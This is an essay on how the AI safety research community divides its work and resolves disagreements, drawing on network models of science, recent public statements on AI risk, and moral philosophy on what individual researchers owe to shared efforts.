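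Kitcher thought a desire for credit could have much the same effect. If the credit for a successful approach goes to one of its researchers at random, each of the ten people on X has about a 6% chance of getting it, while the first person to move to Y would have a 12% chance. People who cared only about credit would keep moving until seven were on X and three on Y, which is nearly the best division. A field can therefore pursue different approaches even when its members agree about the evidence.

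### Four researchers and a new treatment

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, objected that Kitcher's scientists spend their time on theories they think are wrong. In 2007 he described another way to keep variety, in which scientists work on whichever theory they think is best but don't see all of their colleagues' results.

In his example, four medical researchers are considering a new treatment that is better than the old one. They know the old treatment well, so using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Each will try the new treatment only if they think it is more likely than not to be better. At first C and D try it, and both get disappointing results. A result this bad has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The table shows how confident each researcher is that the new treatment is better.

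| Researcher | At the start | If they share all results | If they share nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If the four share their results, all of them fall below 50%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If they share nothing, D carries on and may get results that show the treatment's true value. Such bad luck is not especially rare, since two bad results in a row happen 16% of the time even though the new treatment is better.

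Zollman then simulated many such groups. Each researcher starts with a random level of confidence, tries the treatment they think is better, and updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. A run ends when everybody has given up on the new treatment or everybody is more than 99.99% sure of it. Zollman compared a ring, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everybody sees everyone's results. Over 10,000 runs at each group size, the ring found the better treatment more often, but the complete network was much faster when it did succeed. He also tested every possible network of three to six people, and those with fewer connections tended to be slower but more reliable. In a sparse network, a string of unlucky results discourages only a few people, and somebody usually carries on long enough to correct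 the error.

In 2010 Zollman showed that stubbornness can provide the same protection, because stubborn researchers don't give up after a few bad results. But researchers who are both stubborn and isolated may still disagree long after the evidence should have settled the matter. He concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning variety that lasts only long enough to test the alternatives.

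### How often isolation helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with different numbers and found that the benefit of isolation often vanishes. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage is under two percentage points if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and they found no advantage at 52.5% or above.

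A larger group also needs less protection from settling too early on the wrong answer. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. If a round lasted a week, that would be about five months against 38 years. Someone who expects AGI within a decade would accept the slightly higher risk of error.

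Isolation therefore helps only when a problem is hard, whether because few people are working on it, each experiment yields little data, or the approaches are nearly equally good. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, in which having scientists search for solutions in different ways helps only if the problems are difficult enough. Many alignment questions probably are, since few people work on each and researchers disagree about whether an experiment on a current model is evidence about AGI at all.

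Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues thought it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They preferred that some researchers keep exploring an approach that looks worse, or that the field require more data before accepting or rejecting anything. They also pointed out that better-connected groups do better in a model where some members are only trying to sway the rest. This may apply to AI safety, where many researchers work for companies that sell AI. A group can also explore for longer if its members are less eager to copy the leader. In the *Better than best* model, groups do better when people switch to any solution that improves on their own instead of always adopting the best one they know of. By that reasoning, a new researcher need not join whichever agenda currently looks strongest.

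Zollman's main historical example is also disputed. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer published a study of more than 1,000 people in which he found no bacteria in their stomachs, and for decades few doctors took the bacterial theory of ulcers seriously. Bacteria do cause most ulcers, but Palmer had used a stain that shows them poorly. Zollman thought the study had been too widely read and too convincing. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) used software to analyse the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study, and found that researchers seemed to have abandoned the bacterial theory already. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, and surgeons were treating ulcers with some success by cutting a nerve that controls acid secretion. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that it will be easy to find another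 case in which the free flow of information did harm.

The theoretical argument for variety is thus good, but the evidence that communication threatens it is weak. Zollman (2012) later found, in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, that bringing people with different opinions together can help a group reach a consensus close to the truth, but does not always do so.

### Agreeing on tests while working on different things

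Zollman's four researchers disagree about the new treatment, but they agree completely on how to interpret the results. All of them think a bad result is one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse. Alignment researchers often lack this kind of agreement. Zollman's model gives a reason to worry about early convergence, but not a reason to avoid sharing cruxes.

The essay *Disagreements about Alignment* called only for agreement on what would show that an agenda is useful. People can agree on that and still pursue different agendas. Suppose Priya is 60% confident that an interpretability method will reliably detect deception, while Tom is only 30% confident. Priya works on the method. Tom works on AI control but would join her if his confidence rose above 50%. They agree that a reliable method would pass a certain blind test 60% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time.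 If the method passes, Priya's confidence rises to 82% and Tom's to 56%, so he joins her. If it fails, Priya's confidence falls to 43% and she stops working on the method.

This agreement is risky too, because a reliable method would fail the test 40% of the time, and then nobody would be left working on it. Priya and Tom could reduce the risk by agreeing to run five tests before either of them changes jobs. Priya would then give up only if the method passed at most one test, and a reliable method has about a 9% chance of doing so. A shared crux is safer if the people who share it also agree on how much evidence they need before acting.

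Some people in the community distrust consensus even about priorities. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an experienced organiser of AI safety groups wrote that agreement among organisers on how to rank their possible projects would more likely be groupthink than wisdom. She wanted everyone to form their own opinion, and preferred that organisers coordinate by getting to know each other and each other's projects. The person she was answering said that newcomers can't evaluate dozens of projects from scratch, just as most donors can't evaluate charities without help. He also argued that published ratings make groupthink easier to spot, because a critic can challenge a number more easily than an impression spread over many comment threads.

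His argument works only if the ratings show how much the raters disagree. A project that ten raters each give five out of ten has the same average as one that five raters give ten and five give zero. If only the average were published, newcomers would think the field was indifferent to the second project, which is the more interesting one.

Differences in what people value can be useful too, provided that people report what they reject. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* models scientists who judge approaches by different standards. In the model, a moderately varied group does better than a uniform one under certain conditions. Each scientist must tell the others about every approach they discover, not only the one they adopt, because a colleague may see great value in an idea its discoverer dismissed. AI safety probably loses some of these ideas because they stay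 in private documents.

### One plan for everybody

Scientists usually divide their work without anybody planning it. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) describes how they respond to their own discoveries, their colleagues' findings, and the prospect of grants, prizes and prestige. In 2025 a newcomer to AI safety with a background in business strategy argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that this was not good enough. The newcomer had talked to about 30 people in the field, starting at a conference in the Bay Area, and found no consensus on the overall plan. Many did not think of their work as part of a plan.

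The newcomer proposed testing any project by asking whether AI would be safe if the project succeeded completely. A perfect method for controlling misaligned systems would fail this test, because somebody would still have to make every developer use it. A treaty between the United States and China would also fail unless somebody could enforce it. The newcomer compared researchers who neglect such gaps to a carpenter who spends months on a beautiful door for a community centre, then learns that the building has no walls.

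The proposed remedy was a single public plan, simple enough for anyone to find their own work on it. A rough first version listed four problems to solve (misalignment, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and a fifth task, enforcing the solutions worldwide. The plan would stand until enough people supported a better one. The newcomer expected the first version to have serious flaws but thought they would be useful, because gaps that everyone can see attract people and money.

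One objection is that everybody would then depend on a single plan that might be wrong. The newcomer replied that if the best strategy is to try many things, the plan should include that and set a time limit for it. This partly answers the objection. In the example of approaches X and Y, a plan could assign six people to one and four to the other.

However, the newcomer also wanted critics to offer a better alternative where possible. A strict version of that rule would have shielded the phlogiston theory from criticism until Lavoisier had developed his own theory. Showing that a step in a plan will fail is valuable to the field even if the critic has no replacement for it. The newcomer partly allowed for this by suggesting that such critics could add to a list of problems for the plan to overcome.

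The newcomer's search turned up several plans, including one that seemed a reasonable starting point, and a commenter recommended a technical plan from Google, so a lack of plans is probably not the main obstacle. The field has not united behind any of them, probably partly because of its entrenched disagreements. A researcher who thinks nobody can align superintelligence in the time available will not accept a plan whose first step is to align it. As in a stag hunt, people will also hesitate to change jobs for a plan unless they expect others to follow it. The field would therefore need a lot of coordination work before it could adopt a central plan, though a draft might give people something specific to disagree about.

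### Agreeing on a conclusion for different reasons

People can sometimes act together without settling their disagreements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges might agree that a city may not ban a certain march, even though one values free speech as a path to truth and the other as a right of individuals.

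Sunstein thought such agreements make a society more stable and let people with different beliefs show each other respect. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extend the idea to democratic discussion, and open with an older observation that people who disagree about the ultimate standard of right and wrong often agree about secondary aims.

Ana and Ben could agree in this way about the interpretability programme if Ben learned that its recruits would otherwise leave the field. She would support the grant because of the methods and he because of the training, so they could approve it without discussing whether the methods work. A year later, when the recruits have finished their training, Ana would want to renew the grant and Ben would not. They would then have to discuss the crux they had avoided.

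Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguished agreements on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. People who accept the same phrase can disagree as soon as somebody has to apply it, and people who accept the same practice for different reasons can disagree when circumstances change and those reasons no longer support the same practice. AI safety has examples of both kinds of agreement.

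### The extinction statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in machine learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre said it wanted to create common knowledge that many experts took AI's most severe risks seriously.

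The statement probably did this well. Anybody could read the list of names, and the signatories could see that others had read it. A scientist who had feared looking foolish could now mention extinction alongside the best-known people in the field. Yudkowsky had described this kind of problem in 2009, in which supporters of a cause stay silent while its critics speak up.

The signatories did not say how likely extinction was, what would cause it or what anyone should do, and they could hardly have agreed on those things. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. This specific demand lost supporters on both sides. Bengio signed the letter, but the three company heads did not, and Yudkowsky refused because he thought it asked for too little.

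The same disagreements came back in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement, opposed it and argued that such rules should be federal. The governor vetoed the bill. People could take either side without contradicting the statement, because "a global priority" is compatible with almost any view about who should regulate AI and how.

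### The joint essay of November 2025

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" led to a more detailed attempt. In July 2025 one person from each side and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which the others rewrote until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

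Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement. It uses "strong AGI" to mean systems that match the best people at virtually everything people can do, but work faster and more cheaply. The table gives the points for which the article also records a remaining disagreement.

| Both sides accept | They leave open |
|---|---|
| AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether it will arrive that soon: the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and the others did not expect it any time soon |
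| AI systems may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much a benchmark score says about doing the real job |
| In 2029 AI systems may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Whether such failures will end within about ten years or last much longer |
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other ways of controlling AI will still work on superhuman systems |
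| A secret and rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause an explosion in capabilities or run into outside limits |

They also agreed that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions, that developers should have to be open about their safety measures and submit to independent audits, that governments need more technical expertise, and that spreading AI through the economy is generally good. The *AI 2027* team added that letting AI make important decisions might make sense once somebody has rigorously shown that the systems are safe.

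A legislator can use this list more easily than the 2023 statement. If people who expect superintelligence within a decade and people who expect decades of gradual change both want audits and whistleblower protections, the legislator can vote for both measures without deciding which group is right. One reader was grateful that it would now be harder to argue that caution is pointless because experts disagree.

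The two groups still agree on practices for different reasons. Suppose an AI company automates most of its research in 2028, publishes everything about it, and passes every audit. Narayanan and Kapoor might be content, since they expect outside limits to keep progress slow. *AI 2027* might support making the company stop, because it predicts that most controls will fail as systems become more capable than people. Both groups would have the transparency they asked for but would disagree about what to do with it.

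The authors' agreement about the near future also makes their disagreement harder to settle. Both groups thought that AI would soon saturate most benchmarks, so seeing that happen would be little evidence for either side. One reader asked each side what it could observe in the next two or three years that would change its mind most. The authors said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish their two futures early. After two days of discussion and some careful drafting, they had a list of shared recommendations but still had to look for a double crux.

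The list was probably worth having first. Before the workshop, an observer might have guessed that the two sides disagreed about next year's progress and spent months trying to settle a dispute that did not exist. The essay narrows the search for the actual disagreement to a few questions about later developments, especially what happens when AI systems can do most AI research.

### Agreeing on pace

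"Pacing the Frontier" is a letter published in July 2026. People who want very different speeds can all support pacing, so a letter about it leaves an important question open unless its signatories say what pace they want and for how long.

In an older LessWrong exchange, one commenter thought that even a 10% chance of doom would probably justify delaying AI for a few years. Another replied that someone who put the chance at 10% might still refuse to join a coalition for delay, because its members could not control how long the delay lasted.

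Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, each year of delay costs one, and a three-year delay would halve the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects to gain five units from the delay and lose three, so they support it. Now suppose there is an even chance that the delay will last ten years instead of three, without reducing the risk any further. The expected cost rises to 6.5 units, so this person should oppose the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 50% expects to gain 25 units and should support the delay in both cases.

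These two people could sign the same letter and still disagree about how to end the delay. They may not need to settle how likely catastrophe is, which could take years. It might be enough to agree that the delay ends on a set date unless both vote to extend it. The person who puts the risk at 10% would then avoid an open-ended commitment, and the person who puts it at 50% would get a three-year delay rather than no delay.

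People can't compromise this way when they face an immediate personal choice. Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. Both could have signed a sentence about extinction, but that would not have settled whether either of them should stay.

A joint paper has more room for reasons than a letter. In September 2026 researchers with differing views published one about an intelligence explosion, the rapid gain in capabilities that might follow if AI took over AI research. Co-authors can agree that one development would lead to another while disagreeing about whether the first will happen. They can also agree on a sentence such as "this is a serious possibility" when one of them means 5% and another means 60%. An appendix listing each co-author's probabilities would let readers tell which of these had happened, and would take the co-authors only an extra hour or two.

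## Must an individual researcher do this work?

A field that pursues many approaches at once may still need somebody to work out what would count against each. Whoever does this has to put their own research aside, perhaps for months. People on LessWrong have argued about whether researchers ought to do so, and philosophers have debated for much longer what one person owes to a shared effort when most others contribute nothing.

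### Six months on nothing else

The LessWrong argument took place in the comments on *Review AI Alignment posts*, Oliver Habryka's proposal for reviewing alignment research. Rohin Shah had predicted that reviewers would mostly repeat familiar disagreements. One commenter thought this likely and concluded that the field needed a better way to resolve them. The commenter guessed that researchers had not put in nearly enough effort so far, and that spending about six months solely on resolving disagreements seemed appropriate for anyone not very confident of being on the right side. They admitted that this would need coordination and was presumably "wildly impractical", and suspected that nobody had tried anything on that scale.

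Shah replied that he had spent around six months debating such disagreements, though not all with the same person. He thought the main bottleneck was finding approaches that would make progress. The proposer found this mildly discouraging and asked what would be promising if someone could coordinate everyone as they wished.

The reply contained two ideas. The first was to identify the kinds of reasoning people use and investigate when each leads to the truth. The writer distrusted analogies, for example, and used them only to explain ideas or suggest hypotheses, which then have to be checked by studying the underlying mechanism. The second was to state arguments more precisely so that people could find the specific claims they disagreed about, though the writer warned that many earlier attempts at this had failed.

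Another participant thought people had already put fairly substantial effort into the field's long-standing disagreements. This had produced good writing and changed many readers' minds, but not the minds of the people arguing. The participant found it "absolutely bonkers" that prominent rationalists still disagreed about such basic things, and thought that resolving these disagreements might well take 10 to 100 times as much work. But if you have repeatedly failed at one thing and are making progress on another, it is not crazy to work on the other.

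The proposer was not satisfied. Two experts from different schools will usually fail to agree after a week of talking. Working only on the disagreement for six months is far from standard practice, and the proposer would have been delighted with even one month. Refusing would be reasonable if most researchers gave the other side about a 1% chance of being largely right. The proposer's impression was that many gave it 5% to 25% but thought its arguments too vague to engage with.

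Soares counted 205 hours of his own time. Spending 10 to 100 times as long, as suggested, would take him about one to ten working years. If the higher figure is right, six months would not be nearly enough.

### The argument step by step

We can restate the proposer's case as an argument addressed to one researcher:

1. If AI development goes wrong, the harm will be enormous.
2. You may well be wrong about a crux that your research depends on.
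3. Six months of coordination work could reveal your mistake.
4. You can bear the cost.
5. You therefore ought to do the work.

The conclusion does not follow yet. The third premise would be true even if the chance were one in a million, and the argument does not rule out a better use of the six months.

Few people in AI safety would reject the first premise, but it does little to favour coordination work, because the research you would put aside aims to prevent the same catastrophe. If the harm would be ten times worse than you thought, six months of searching for cruxes and six months of good alignment research are both ten times more valuable. The size of the harm matters more to someone choosing between coordination work and a job outside the field.

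The second premise is plausible, even though the proposer's range of 5% to 25% was only an impression of what colleagues believe. A research programme usually rests on several cruxes. If yours rests on three independent ones and you are 85% sure of each, there is a 39% chance that at least one is false. But the opponent you talk to may not know which one, and may be wrong too.

The premise also applies to more than one disagreement. Besides the circle around Soares and Yudkowsky, Shah listed supporters of "shard theory", which is about how training gives a system many partial values, and people who want to use AI systems to help humans supervise other AI systems. A researcher obliged to spend six months on each of four rival schools would need two years. For a researcher who has to choose among them, the obvious choice is the school most likely to change their mind, which may not be the one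 whose members are most eager to talk.

The third premise is the weakest. Soares's long conversations produced little convergence, and Shah's six months left him unsure where progress would come from. The proposer could answer that neither man tried the concentrated version, and failed short conversations are indeed weak evidence against it. Suppose a week of talks has a 2% chance of success if persistence matters and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Ten failed weeks would then lower the probability that persistence matters from 50% to only 47%. But Soares had spent perhaps 100 hours with Christiano alone, and both had written about the same questions for years. If six months would be enough, we should expect that much work to have produced at least some sign of progress.

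Some cruxes are hard to find even when both people are willing. A commenter on *abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, another LessWrong post, was happy to debate whether some other type of research would be more likely to succeed. But the commenter's view was basically a guess about method, and therefore "doubly/triply hard to find cruxes about". After six months, such a person might have learned a great deal about the opponent's guesses without producing a claim that either could check.

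### What two half-years could buy

To see how much these doubts matter, suppose Nadia and Oscar belong to rival schools and each spend six months on their disagreement. Together they give up one researcher-year, meaning a year of one researcher's work. Nadia thinks there is a 15% chance that Oscar's side is right. If it is, there is a 5% chance that the six months will settle the matter, and people on Nadia's side will then redirect ten years of work that would otherwise have been wasted. For each person who would change course, the expected gain is

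0.15 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.075 researcher-years.

The discussion therefore pays for itself only if about 13 people would change course. The table gives the number for other degrees of doubt.

| Chance that the other side is right | Expected gain per person | People needed to repay one researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 years | 200 |
| 5% | 0.025 years | 40 |
| 15% | 0.075 years | about 13 |
| 25% | 0.125 years | 8 |

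These numbers support the proposer's distinction between a researcher who gives the other side a 1% chance and one who gives it 5% to 25%. If Nadia works on the kind of step-by-step alignment where Arb Research counts more than 500 full-time workers, fewer than 3% of them would have to follow her to reach thirteen. If she belongs to a school of ten, the discussion would not be worthwhile even if all of them followed.

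Most of the benefit of this work goes to others. Nadia gives up half a year, and the expected improvement in her own later work is worth about four weeks of her time. If she cared only about her own output, she would refuse, even if 100 colleagues would benefit.

The result depends heavily on the 5%, which is a guess. It also depends on researchers having ten years before their work stops mattering, because AGI has arrived or somebody has automated their jobs. If they have only three, about 44 people would have to change course instead of 13. The calculation also assumes that work on the wrong side is worthless and that all work after the change is useful. Much of the work would be of some use either way, so the gain is smaller.

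A worse omission is that Oscar might persuade Nadia when he is wrong. There is an 85% chance that her side was right to begin with. If the discussion has even a 1% chance of talking her out of a correct view, the expected loss for each person who follows her is

0.85 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.085 researcher-years,

which is more than the expected gain. In that case, having more followers only makes things worse. Nadia should therefore want colleagues to check whatever changed her mind before they change jobs. She should also be wary of a long discussion that she can end only by giving in.

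The calculation also leaves out Oscar's colleagues. Assuming one of the two sides is right, Nadia thinks there is an 85% chance that these colleagues are wasting their careers. With the same 5% chance of settling the matter, she expects to gain 0.425 researcher-years for each colleague who would change course, so three such colleagues would be enough to make up for the time spent. This weakens the proposer's exception for people who are very confident, because someone who is 99% sure of being right has even more to gain from correcting the other side, provided the other side will listen. Soares gave a better excuse than confidence alone, which was that he had tried to persuade people on the other side and it hadn't worked.

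Nadia and Oscar may thus both have good reason to turn up, each mainly to teach the other. A discussion in which both people mainly want to teach is unlikely to settle anything, so the 5% figure may be too high for the people who find the calculation most convincing.

### What else the researcher could do

The calculation treats the six months as ordinary research time, but Nadia may have a better use for them. If she could mentor two newcomers and raise each one's chance of staying in the field for ten years by ten percentage points, that would be worth two researcher-years. If Oscar could do the same, they would give up four researcher-years by talking to each other, and about 53 of Nadia's colleagues would have to change direction to make up for it. But if Nadia's side is wrong, the newcomers she trains will probably learn her mistake, so she should discount the value of mentoring by her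 doubt about her side's view.

The participant who defended turning to other work had a similar comparison in mind. Researchers can see progress on an experiment after a few weeks, but they may argue about foundations for years without making any. *The Field of AI Alignment* gives a reason to be careful with this defence, arguing that selection favours people who do easy things, whether or not they are the right things. This is the streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. A researcher who chooses tractable problems will publish more, get the next grant and train students who choose similar problems. After ten years, most researchers will be working on tractable problems, even if solving them does not help.

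The same essay acknowledges that the easy things may be the right ones to do. Progress on an experiment is some evidence that it is worthwhile, but a lack of progress on cruxes does not show that they are unimportant. Nadia should ask what her experiments would be worth if Oscar were right. If she could publish the same results and get the same praise either way, she can learn little from her success about whether to carry on.

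She could also wait. The MIRI colleague who defended Soares's use of his time suggested that convergence may become easier once the field matures and researchers can state their arguments in established formal terms instead of relying on intuition. If waiting three years raised the chance of settling the matter from 5% to 10%, the expected gain per person would rise from 0.075 to 0.105 researcher-years, even though only seven of the ten years would be left to redirect. If waiting raised the chance only to 6%, the gain would fall to 0.063. The break-even point is about 7%. Somebody who expects AGI soon has less reason to wait, unless models from the next few years will produce the evidence that the two sides need.

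Another way to reduce the burden is to send less sought-after people from each side. The proposer thought this would be more realistic, since Shah's or Christiano's time might be too valuable for a six-month discussion. The replacements would still have to know their subject well, and their colleagues would have to trust them enough to act on the result. A capable junior researcher might understand Christiano's position after six months of study, but fewer people would change course because a junior researcher had changed their mind.

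### A child in a pond

Even if the discussion is worth the effort, somebody might deny that Nadia has a duty to take part. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer defended a principle that would give her one: if you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it. For example, you should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child even if you ruin your clothes. Singer argued that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help makes a difference, so affluent people ought to give far more to famine relief than they do.

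Unlike the rescuer at the pond, who can be nearly certain of saving the child, Nadia has a 0.75% chance of discovering that her side is wrong. A small chance can be worth taking when the stakes are high, but if she took every such chance, anyone who could describe a large enough disaster could dictate how she spends her time. She needs to compare this chance with the others she could pursue in the same time.

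The other difference is what she would sacrifice. A rescuer loses some clothes, while Nadia would lose six months of work on the same problem. If that work is about as valuable as the discussion, Singer's exception for things of comparable moral importance applies, and she has no duty to stop. He also offered a weaker principle, which requires us to prevent bad things only when we need not sacrifice anything morally significant. Six months of good alignment research is morally significant, so this principle doesn't require her to stop either. Under Singer's argument, researchers therefore have little obligation to join the discussion if their own work is going well, and more if they privately doubt that their next project will help and intend to do it mainly because it will look good to an employer.

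Many philosophers have objected that Singer's principle demands too much, since there is always another life to save. Samuel Scheffler proposed in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that each person may give extra weight to their own interests and projects. On his view, you may refuse a sacrifice that would help others somewhat more than it would harm you, but not one that would help them vastly more.

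This permission is relevant when Nadia herself would suffer, for example by losing a promotion or spending the last six months of her grant on something that future employers do not value. But she can't use it to justify protecting her alignment research, because she does that research largely for other people's sake. If the discussion would help them more than the research would, her reasons for being in the field favour the discussion. Two researchers with the same opinions may have different duties, because one with a permanent post and a supportive employer has less to lose than one who would have to break a contract to say what they think.

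### Other people's share

Nadia might also complain that 200 researchers would benefit but only she and Oscar are doing anything. Liam Murphy took this kind of complaint seriously in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He regarded beneficence, the promotion of other people's good, as a shared project. In his view, I don't have to sacrifice more when others fail to contribute than I would if everyone did their part.

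Suppose that finding and testing the field's main cruxes would take 20 researcher-years. Divided equally among 200 people, the work would take about five weeks each. If only ten people were willing, each would have to work for two years to make up for the rest. Under Murphy's principle, they could stop after five weeks, whereas under Singer's they should continue for as long as the work did more good than anything else they could do.

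The usual objection to Murphy uses the pond example again, this time with two drowning children. You and a stranger pass them, and the stranger walks away. You have saved one child and could easily save the other. It seems monstrous to leave the second child because you have done your share. You may resent the stranger, and perhaps demand compensation later, but the child did nothing to deserve being abandoned. Anja Karnein, in "Putting Fairness in Its Place" (2014), is among those who defend a duty to take up the slack.

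That objection is strongest when it is easy to do what others have left undone, and two years of coordination work is not easy. It also assumes that one person can do another's part. Nadia can write a summary that a colleague was supposed to write, but she can't change the colleague's mind about a crux or promise that the colleague will act on the answer. So she may owe more than her share of the writing, but if Oscar's school refuses to talk, extra months of her work can't replace its members in the discussion.

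It is also unclear what to count toward Murphy's limit, which applies to everything a person does for others, not separately to each good cause. A researcher who took a large pay cut to work on alignment may already have done more than their share, and so would owe no coordination work. But the same researcher might say that they enjoy the work and gave up nothing. Fairness among researchers is easier to judge if we look only at the tasks that come with using a shared good. Someone who relies on other people's maps and reviews for years, but refuses to answer a ten-minute question about their own view, is treating those people unfairly, however low their salary is.

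### When one contribution seems to change nothing

A researcher may agree that the field should share its cruxes and still think that their own contribution makes no difference. Shelly Kagan discussed this kind of excuse in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). He imagined a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order, but a customer who does not know where they are in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of making that purchase, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders.

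Suppose a shared map of cruxes becomes useful only when 25 people have filled it in, at which point it saves the field 200 researcher-days. Filling it in takes each person two days. If you think anywhere from 0 to 49 other people will contribute, with each number equally likely, there is a 2% chance that exactly 24 will. Your contribution then saves four days on average, so you should make it. If you are fairly sure that only about five others will contribute, the chance that you will be the 25th is practically zero, and you should do something else. Kagan's reasoning works well for a customer who knows nothing about the butcher's sales, but researchers often have a good idea of how few colleagues will join.

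Kagan thought that every such case must have a point at which one more act makes a difference. Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that some may not. A map might gradually become clearer as people add to it, without any reader noticing the effect of a single entry. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), she argued that you can have a reason to act even in these cases. Your act helps if it is part of what causes the result and if, when you act, the result might still fail to happen because too few people do the same. Adding your cruxes to a map can meet these conditions if the map may never attract enough people, but not if it already has plenty.

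Nefsky's account explains why "it makes no difference" is a poor excuse, but not how strong Nadia's reason to work on the map is. Two days on the map and two days helping a student may both be worthwhile. She still has to judge which matters more, and that depends partly on how many other people contribute.

Many tasks avoid the problem. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, one participant complained that people were treating reviews as a stag hunt. The participant argued that more reviewers would make the process more valuable, but that a single thoughtful review already makes one post clearer, and people could do a little more each year as the habit spread. Shah broadly agreed and thought something like this was already happening among people working on prosaic alignment, which tries to align systems built with roughly today's methods. A researcher who won't join a six-month project until others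 do can still write one review.

### How much a duty can leave open

Immanuel Kant distinguished perfect duties, which require or forbid particular acts, from imperfect duties, which require us to adopt an aim but leave us some freedom in pursuing it. If I promise to meet you at noon, I have to be there at noon. If I have a duty to help others, I may choose whom to help and when, but I can't choose never to help anyone.

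The duty to help resolve the field's disagreements is probably imperfect, meaning that researchers have some freedom to choose when and how to act on it. It is therefore hard to say that a researcher has violated it in a given month, but easier over ten years. Someone who throughout that time always has a more urgent paper to finish, and never tells a critic what would change their own mind, does not have the aim of resolving disagreements. Making a promise also reduces a researcher's freedom. If Nadia pledges to join a discussion provided that nine others do, and nine others do, she must attend even if she has since thought of a better use for the afternoon.

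Hrishikesh Joshi defends a more specific duty in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* (2021). Each of us knows only a little and relies on what others share. Social pressure can keep some kinds of evidence from being shared, because people protect their reputations by staying silent, and everybody else then forms beliefs from a one-sided sample. Joshi concludes that we have a duty to say what we think, even though each person would find it safer to leave that to somebody else.

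The damage can be large even when nobody lies. Suppose ten researchers each test an alignment method. Six get results that are twice as likely if the method works, and four get results that are twice as likely if it doesn't. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all ten results should be 80% confident that the method works. If three of the four researchers with unfavourable results don't report them, the reader sees six favourable results and one unfavourable, and becomes 97% confident.

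Useful doubts can easily go unspoken. In the LessWrong exchange, Shah said he would have kept his mixed opinion of reviewing to himself if Habryka had not named him as a supporter. He did not want to discourage people from trying, and thought someone working on the idea full-time might see possibilities he had missed. Another participant apologised for picking on Shah and Shlegeris when they had been willing to risk speaking up, and presumed that others felt the same way but had not commented.

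Shah's reason for silence was considerate and has some merit, because a well-known researcher who comments after five minutes' thought can end a project that deserved a trial. But the organisers were better off knowing that two of the people they hoped to recruit expected the reviews to be poor. Shah addressed both concerns by stating his prediction and saying how little thought he had given it.

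Joshi's duty is much lighter than the proposer's. It requires you to say what you believe and what evidence you have, which may take an hour, but not to spend six months finding out why someone disagrees. It also has limits in this field. A researcher who has discovered a way around a company's safety measures should not publish it simply to explain their pessimism, and employees may have promised to keep some of their evidence secret. Both can often still say how worried they are and that they are withholding part of the reason.

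### Heroic responsibility and its critics

Yudkowsky has promoted a far more demanding ideal. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published online between 2010 and 2015, Harry tells Hermione that someone with "heroic responsibility" who reports a problem to a teacher is still responsible for the outcome if the teacher does nothing. He accepts neither the rules nor having tried one's best as an excuse. The proposer's call for extraordinary efforts belongs to the same tradition. Yudkowsky used nearly the same words in a 2008 essay to mean breaking out of one's usual routine rather than just working harder.

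The ideal directly addresses the volunteer's dilemma, because a person who feels responsible for the outcome cannot simply hope that somebody else will act. It also suits tasks that are in nobody's job description at a safety organisation, such as finding out why MIRI and its critics disagree, because there is no responsible party to wait for.

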